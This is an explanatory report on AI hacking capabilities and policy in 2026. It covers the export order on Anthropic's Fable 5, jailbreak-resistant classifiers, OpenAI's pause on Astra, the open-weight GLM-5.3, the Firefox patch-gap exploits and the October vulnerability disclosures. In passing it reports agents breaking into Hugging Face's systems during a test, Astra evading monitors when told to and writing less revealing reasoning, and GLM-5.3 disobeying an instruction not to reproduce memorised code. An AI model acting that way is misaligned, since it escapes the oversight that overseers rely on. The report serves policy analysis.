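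The evidence does favour Anthropic on building a working attack. Fort says his experiments do not show open models discovering a flaw and exploiting it from start to finish. The models he tested could describe how an attack might work, and some suggested plausible ways around a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome, but nobody tried their suggestions. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly measuring exploit-building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months.

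People who saw little difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had often looked at the early version of Mythos Preview. That version was close to GPT-5.5, and each finished AISI's corporate attack test in 3 of 10 attempts. Glasswing partners had the stronger version of Mythos Preview.

By these figures, Anthropic led its nearest rival by a few months in building exploits and perhaps not at all in finding flaws. OpenAI also put strict limits on the public version of GPT-5.5 and kept a less restricted one for vetted defenders, so its release did not immediately give attackers the same ability. If progress had followed the trend, the frontier would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, but a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was already available in August.

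## Restricting the strongest models in summer 2026: the export order, vetted access and the pause on Astra

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began selling the public a model at least as strong as Claude Mythos Preview, which it had declined to put on general sale two months earlier. It thought it could now block the dangerous uses and allow the rest. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign users, and within the week a Chinese company published the weights of a rival model. In August OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability.

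### One model under two names

Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the defenders in Project Glasswing. The two versions differ in their safeguards, some of which Anthropic removed from Mythos 5.

Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange for hacking, biology and chemistry, and signs of distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic set the classifiers to also flag many harmless requests, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

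Users can try to get past such safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to trick the system. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Outside testers searched Fable 5 for more than 1,000 hours without finding one, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks for good. It also began keeping all customer traffic for 30 days to catch attacks spread over many requests.

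### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, says Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was switching both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

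Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports the government's explanation that a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, believed it had found a way to get Mythos-level abilities out of Fable 5.

Anthropic disagreed. It says that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

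If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew two models over something people could already do with another model, which nobody can withdraw. Officials may have feared that anyone who got past the safeguards once could get further. That was a reasonable worry on 12 June, but nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the end of the month.

### A doubtful use of export law

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had sent similar private letters to chip companies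 before, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to foreigners from every country, including allies.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that using a model amounts to exporting it. Customers receive the model's answers but never its weights. Commerce had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to such access.

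The government's best reply is that distillation can pass on some of the model's abilities through its answers alone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, since the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled programs even though engineers can work backwards from them to something like the source code.

An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Members of Congress had already asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis of the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to do so (S&P Global, 2026).

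### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners, all American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

For two weeks, the order also took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to repair software. The damage was probably limited, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and Glasswing members could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, which was nearly as good. Foreign partners had to wait longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating their access on 30 June.

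Anthropic helped to end the order by training a new classifier and making promises about the future. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's final letter mentions a pledge to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for later models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

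Anthropic adds that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, it is hard to see why Fable 5 had to be unavailable while Anthropic improved them.

Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are correct, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure.

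### Did GLM-5.2 make the order pointless?

Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) gives both dates, and NVIDIA (2026) also lists 16 June for the weights. The model has 753 billion parameters, too many to train in four days, so the order can have affected only the timing of the release and how Z.ai presented it. Z.ai's founder did connect the release to the order. In *GLM-5.2 Open-Sourced* (jietang), a post that survives on a news aggregator, he called the sudden restriction of some frontier models "deeply regrettable".

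The timing looked bad for Washington, which had cut foreigners off from the best American models just days before anyone could download a strong Chinese one. Some people even said that GLM-5.2 was as good as Mythos at finding flaws.

The evidence for that was thin. SecureWorld's *Alert* traces the comparison to a test by the security company Semgrep on a single type of web flaw, which lets a user get someone else's data by changing an identifier in a request. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% on a measure that combines how many real flaws a system finds with how many of its reports are correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, scored 32–37%. Z.ai also claimed to match Mythos more broadly.

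Government testers placed GLM-5.2 much lower. AISI found it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and with the older Opus 4.5 on long ones, and CAISI (2026) put its overall abilities near those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 almost never managed to exploit Firefox, while Mythos Preview usually succeeded. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes GLM-5.2 writing custom exploits, but the model would not have given an attacker the capabilities of Mythos 5.

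GLM-5.2 does not show that the export order was pointless, because there was still something to protect in June. Kimi K2.7 weakens the government's case more, because it could already do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. GLM-5.2 mattered more commercially. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that it was praised for matching Opus 4.8 at working independently. That gave foreign businesses that had just lost Fable 5 a reason to try a Chinese supplier.

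### The White House's voluntary reviews

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to powerful models before releasing them widely. It also provided for a clearinghouse for agencies to handle information about software flaws. Anthropic promised to take part, to let officials test its safeguards as well as its models, and to set aside compute for their research.

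On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Its compliance may not have been entirely voluntary, because its rival's best models had just gone offline overnight and it was not in a strong position to refuse.

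Neither Mayer Brown nor Anthropic describes any separate terms for open-weight models. An American company could voluntarily submit such a model for testing before publishing it, but the framework gives officials no power over a developer, such as Z.ai, that declines to take part. The remedies used in June, a new classifier and a list of approved users, would not work once a model's weights were published.

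### OpenAI pauses some of its work on Astra

OpenAI restrained itself in August, before anyone outside could use the model in question. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without human help:

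- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them;
- invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. The public therefore heard about it almost at once, whereas Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the model was announced.

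OpenAI paused work twice. The first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of exploit-writing. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure. The second pause applied to work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter rules, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run also stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

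The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as running the models it covers. If it raises a top-level alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. Most of the measures addressed theft or what the model might do by itself, and they did little to give software companies time to fix their software. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning.

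OpenAI also gave different users different permissions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the public version refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model, so OpenAI also runs classifiers. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate defensive work in the meantime.

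The results on Astra's behaviour were mixed. OpenAI set traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell into them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says Astra's written reasoning reveals less, and that the model can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. The monitoring that OpenAI had just expanded depends partly on that reasoning.

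### What later tests found

Later tests supported OpenAI's caution, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploit-writing, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had known about. In another trial it escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser, a barrier that Anthropic had left out of its Firefox test of Mythos Preview. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

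On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had taken over the research systems of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. They started with no passwords and no instructions beyond that goal. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

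| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

This looks much like the second route to OpenAI's Critical level, except that the models skipped an important step, breaking in from outside. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a wrongly configured router let them pose as machines inside the network. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and no human or AI team was responding to the attack. But better tools or a skilled human partner could have made the models more effective.

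AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's safeguards off, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risks made in 2025 or earlier as out of date.

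## GLM-5.3: a comparable open-weight model after less than five months, and what followed

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and made it available for anyone to download on 28 August. It was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at building software attacks. Anthropic's lead had lasted 143 days from its announcement of Mythos Preview, or 185 days from 24 February, when its staff began using an early version. A run of serious software flaws and break-ins in October gave people a first chance to see how much harm the end of that lead had done.

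### Two weeks' notice

Z.ai said it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Only selected security partners could use it in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights.

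Z.ai still meant to publish the model. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Z.ai promised to audit selected open-source projects and to give defenders access to the model. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai had already used GLM-5.3 to search real software and counted 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some that were about 40 years old.

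The two-week delay gave a maintainer who first heard of the danger on 14 August time to fix perhaps one serious flaw, since those found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. The delay was more useful for giving Z.ai time to prepare its safeguards, but Anthropic got past them with simple methods in most of its tests, and within days of the release other developers had published versions with weakened refusals. Z.ai had also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but no company can enforce that restriction on a model that people run on their own machines.

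OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By then Z.ai had committed to a release date, and no government outside China had an obvious way to stop the release.

### The same base model, trained for longer

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published in June. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to post-training, specifically to more reinforcement learning and to artificial practice environments. The practice tasks were longer and more varied than before.

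GLM-5.3 was a large improvement over GLM-5.2. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only 73 days after GLM-5.2's.

This makes it hard to predict the spread of dangerous abilities from the size of training runs. A forecaster counting new base models would have found none from Z.ai between June and August. A law that applied above a threshold of total training compute might have covered GLM-5.3, since the compute used to train a base model counts towards every model built on it. But it would probably have covered GLM-5.2 too, and total compute would have been a poor guide to how much more dangerous GLM-5.3 was.

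Testing a model when it comes out has a similar weakness. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and there is no reason to think it was wrong about that model. But the weights were already public, so any group with enough compute, skill and practice tasks could have tried to do what Z.ai did next. The danger of an open-weight model therefore includes whatever a capable group could add to it in the months after its release.

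It is hard to say how many groups could have done this. DeepSeek added reasoning to its V3 model for about a twentieth of what V3 had cost, but training a model to hack is probably more expensive, because software tasks take longer to check than mathematics problems. If Z.ai also trained on the outputs of American models, as US agencies allege, some of the improvement probably came from those outputs, and a group without them would have needed longer.

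Accounts also differ on whether Z.ai was aiming for this ability. Axios reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks, while eWeek reports that Z.ai presented the ability as emergent, meaning that it arose without being the target. Both could be partly true if practice at finding flaws also taught the model to combine them into attacks. Leaving hacking exercises out of training might only delay such an ability, since Mythos Preview acquired its own without any special training in hacking and a developer could hardly leave out programming too.

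### How close GLM-5.3 came to the closed models

The published comparisons cover different skills and set GLM-5.3 against different rivals.

| Test | Who ran or reported it | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws in code | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning a given flaw into a working attack | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks finished in 2 hours, then in 6 | Z.ai | 105, then 130 | Mythos 5: 181, then 247 |
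| ExploitBench | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| A harder exploit-building test | Anthropic | 4 of 100 tasks | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6: none |
| Attacks with several dependent stages | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test |

Z.ai's best result, on CyberGym, is the least informative. In this benchmark, a model receives some information about a flaw and must show that the flaw is real, and its success depends heavily on how much information it receives. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that in the paper introducing the benchmark, GPT-4.1 succeeded 3% of the time with the least help and 17% with the most. On 18 August, the benchmark maintainers' public leaderboard did not yet include Z.ai's score.

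Another problem with any test that uses known flaws is that the model may remember the code. Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on flaw-finding tasks in open-source code and examined the successful runs. In about 80% of them, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. In another test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so. Memory could also inflate CyberGym scores, though Irregular did not test that.

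Z.ai's figures for building attacks are more believable, since they show its model losing. Mythos 5 also gained more from extra time, finishing another 66 tasks between the second hour and the sixth, compared with 25 for GLM-5.3. Z.ai has an interest in being compared with Mythos, even unfavorably. KrASIA reports that its Hong Kong shares had risen more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, although they fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3.

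Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, its April model, on ExploitBench, using flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The benchmark gives a model a flaw and measures whether it can build a complete attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 14% (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). If the attempts were independent, chance alone could easily produce that difference, and the true gap could be anything from six percentage points in Mythos Preview's favour to three in GLM-5.3's.

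These success rates are far below the 54% that Z.ai reported on a test with the same name, so the two companies must have run or scored it differently. But both companies' results place GLM-5.3 about level with Anthropic's April model and clearly behind its June one.

Anthropic's harder test required a model to take full control of how a program runs. GLM-5.3 managed this on only 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, but GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed on all of them. A model with a true success rate of 4% would score zero on 100 tasks less than 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

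Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 on real software. In one session, the model worked for about a day, with less than an hour of supervision from a researcher. It found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack. It could not have memorized these flaws, because nobody had published them. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an attack in eight hours, for $20.40 and 20 minutes of a researcher's time. But these were single sessions guided by experts who know where a model should look, and Anthropic did not give Mythos Preview the same tasks for comparison.

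Anthropic's interests pull in two directions. It sells closed models, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, present the release as confirmation of the warning that Anthropic gave in April. On the other hand, few companies enjoy announcing that a free product matches one they had considered too dangerous to sell. CAISI, a US government body with its own stake in how far ahead American companies appear to be, reached a similar result. On 17 September it described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of benchmarks. Four months before the release was late April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. (Epoch AI's index of hacking ability puts the gap at six to seven months.)

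Irregular found a much wider gap on longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once in simulated networks where each stage of the attack depended on the one before. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios, and another closed model completed all 12 of its own. Irregular sells security expertise and benefits when customers worry about AI, but here it reported a weakness in GLM-5.3.

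GLM-5.3 ended Anthropic's lead in writing exploits, the ability that had worried Anthropic most in April, but perhaps not in taking over networks. Mythos Preview could take over a small simulated company network from start to finish, and GLM-5.3's record in Irregular's scenarios leaves some doubt that it could do so as reliably.

CAISI's four-month estimate may overstate an attacker's disadvantage, because its comparison included American models that only vetted users could get. A criminal who could not pass the vetting would have had to get around the safeguards on a public model like Claude Fable 5, and might well have found GLM-5.3 more useful than any other model.

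### The patch gap

Epoch AI's October study tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap, the period between a security fix appearing in public source code and reaching users' computers. Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. Anyone who recognises one as a security fix can work out the flaw behind it, and every user is still exposed to that flaw until the fix arrives.

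The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public at the time. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, then left it alone. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model itself picked out the security fixes and decided which flaws to combine. The goal was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

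GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, put the cost at about $1,000 of compute per attack. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours, according to the Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). If users get a fix a week after it becomes public, an attacker working at that speed has at least five days to use the exploit.

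All six attacks succeeded, but this is slightly less impressive than it sounds because each one also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found again each time. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159, on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. The experiments show that GLM-5.3 could combine public fixes with a discovery of its own, but not how often it would succeed against a version of Firefox without that flaw. The same method failed on Chrome after the researchers had spent about $100,000, a hundred times the cost of each Firefox attack.

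Mythos Preview built working exploits from only 8 of 18 Firefox patches, but this also doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is better, because Anthropic counted individual patches, whereas Epoch let GLM-5.3 choose the most promising fixes in each release. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* also shows that hiding the source code does not close the patch gap. Mythos Preview built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows without access to the source code.

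An attacker still has to find victims, get the attack to them and avoid detection. But writing the exploit used to require scarce experts, which protected users who were slow to update. Epoch recommends that developers shorten the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it, and avoid publishing fixes together if someone could combine the flaws behind them. Mozilla can do both by changing its release schedule. Volunteer projects would find it harder, because other organisations package and distribute their software.

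### What happened in October

Epoch published its study at the end of a month that many people were already calling "Black October", a name that spread after several pieces of alarming news arrived within about a week. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, revisited the main ones after the excitement had died down.

| Affected software or service | Fixed or contained | Attacks known by early November |
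|---|---|---|
| PHP, a language that runs on most web servers | 21 October | Widespread attempts; attackers took over 24 firewalls |
| Brotli, Google's data-compression software | 21 October | CISA listed the flaw as exploited; few public details |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware |
| GitLab, where developers store code: most severe flaw | 21 October | None reported |
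| GitLab: an earlier flaw | 12 October | Attempts, including one aimed at the Alpine Linux project |
| eMudhra, which issues certificates that identify websites | 17 October | No confirmed misuse |

The PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, caused the most alarm because around 70% of websites reportedly run some version of PHP. An attacker could use them to run code on a server without needing a password. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) rates their severity 9.2 out of 10 and notes that, for versions 8.1 and older, the PHP project published only minimal fixes rather than a full release, and others had to build those fixes into their own packages.

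The security company Calif found these flaws in early August using OpenAI's models and human expertise, and OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found them independently. Researchers had noticed some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 but thought them too complicated to exploit. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes a Wiz researcher who told *WIRED* that the bug had been no use to an attacker, "at least, not a human one".

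The disclosure went badly. Sundararajan's *Black October* recounts that details of the attack leaked before the patch was ready. OpenAI announced the same day that it had found critical flaws in PHP, and the announcement drew far more attention to them. Volunteers had to do much of the repair work in a hurry. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Amazon had recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before disclosure, and could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw so early.

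Few of the millions of attempted attacks are known to have succeeded, probably because attackers have to adapt an attack on PHP to each target. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attacks by 24 October, according to *WIRED*. Two days later, the security company Dream Research reported that attackers had taken over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including two belonging to an organisation linked to the US government. The disruption was more widespread than the theft, with the UK government taking 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution.

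Other reports that month described attackers using AI. Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers* lists a Microsoft warning that a Chinese group was using AI to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. It also lists an attack on 16 South Korean banks and investment companies in which the hackers used AI agents. Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the firewall attackers' machines but had no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

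Nobody appears to have publicly traced any of these break-ins to GLM-5.3, and some of the trouble started too early for the model to be responsible. Calif found the PHP flaws before Z.ai announced the model. Plex had fixed its flaws in early August, so the break-ins there owed more to users' slow updating than to a new discovery. According to The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?*, the compromise of the backup program AOMEI Backupper, which people also included in Black October, took place between April and July.

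Hacktron's own experiment also counts against the idea that open-weight models drove the PHP attacks. It measured how long AI models took to adapt the exploit to a new target. Frontier models did it in hours, while the open models it tested failed. Hacktron expects the gap to shrink.

None of this rules out a role for GLM-5.3. When someone misuses a closed model, the developer has records of the requests and may notice. Z.ai has no such records when someone runs GLM-5.3 on rented or private machines, and investigators can seldom tell from a finished exploit which model helped write it. Misuse of an open-weight model could therefore stay hidden much longer than misuse of Claude or GPT.

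The best-supported account of October is that defenders, using closed models, found old flaws faster than maintainers could quietly fix them, and attackers rushed to exploit the flaws that defenders had made public. More published flaws do not necessarily mean more successful attacks, but each one requires users to install a fix before attackers exploit it. IBTimes UK's *'Black October' Alert* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, expects the disclosures to continue for a long time.

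### Who predicted this best?

A few weeks before Black October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little evidence that anything had changed. He concluded that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends and not a sudden jump in risk. He wrote that the people warning about open weights were in effect predicting that these models would cripple digital infrastructure, and that they would probably be wrong.

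After the October news, Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, where he collects some of the warnings from April to check whether he had been fair to them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, because attackers would have new flaws to use in essentially all software.

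Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He admitted that he should have defined "fine", and that the word understates what is coming for anyone not already expecting a difficult period. He also gave more credit to those who had described a new era of instability without predicting catastrophe. In his view, the chaos had so far mainly affected people who run large digital services. He said a working exploit is only one step towards real harm, citing Epoch's Firefox attack, in which the attacker still has to get people to visit the page.

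On the evidence up to early December, "disaster" was the least accurate forecast for GLM-5.3. The weights had been public for 14 weeks with no sign of a collapse in basic services. Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI researcher, had compared 21 October to the beginning of March 2020 and wondered about "internet lockdowns" within a couple of months. Some organisations temporarily took websites down, but nothing on that scale had followed. Lambert's impression that little had changed also looked wrong within weeks. His prediction of an acceleration fits the evidence best, although most of the documented acceleration came from defenders using closed models.

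Anthropic's forecast is hard to score at all. It said the fallout "could be severe", which is compatible with almost any outcome.

Lambert's claim about April is harder to test than his claim about GLM-5.3. Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August faced software that defenders had been repairing since April. Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of security bugs. If Mythos Preview's weights had leaked on 7 April, attackers would have had the model on the same day as defenders, and many of those bugs would still have been there. A calm autumn could therefore mean either that open weights are manageable or that Anthropic's head start worked.

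The small share of flaws repaired favours Lambert. By 2 November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If a large stock of unrepaired flaws were enough to cause a disaster once attackers had a strong model, there should have been more signs of one by then. The head start cannot explain the lack of a disaster where flaws were left unrepaired. The most important flaws may have been among those fixed, or attackers may need more than two months to adopt a new tool.

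GLM-5.3's weakness at long attacks is another possible explanation. If the model could write exploits but usually failed to complete an operation, criminals without much skill would have gained little from it. This explanation is less reassuring, because the protection will last only until an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's scenarios.

### November and after

Defenders kept finding flaws in software that others had already searched. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for a limited group of customers who test systems by attacking them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that the model had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla had been cleaning up with AI since February. OpenAI had also used the model on the core of Linux. That project cost $1.2 million and covered 948 flaws or possible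 flaws (press accounts differ on which), about $1,270 each. According to the trade publication *CyberScoop*, OpenAI reported everything to the software's owners, who patched it.

The 81 further flaws found in Firefox suggest that many more remain, even in a product whose developers have money, staff and early access to the best models. So far, each stronger model has been able to find flaws that the previous one could not. Jake Williams, a security expert, told *WIRED* in October that there is "only so much of this low-hanging fruit", and he may be right in the long run.

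By December the closed models had pulled well ahead again, with both Astra models beating AISI's hardest simulated network. But many defenders could not use the strongest models' full capabilities. Some security researchers told *TechCrunch* that the limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Defenders can download GLM-5.3 too, and for a small team that no company has vetted, it may be the best tool available for checking its own software.

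## Biology: a danger that cannot be patched and may not need the largest models

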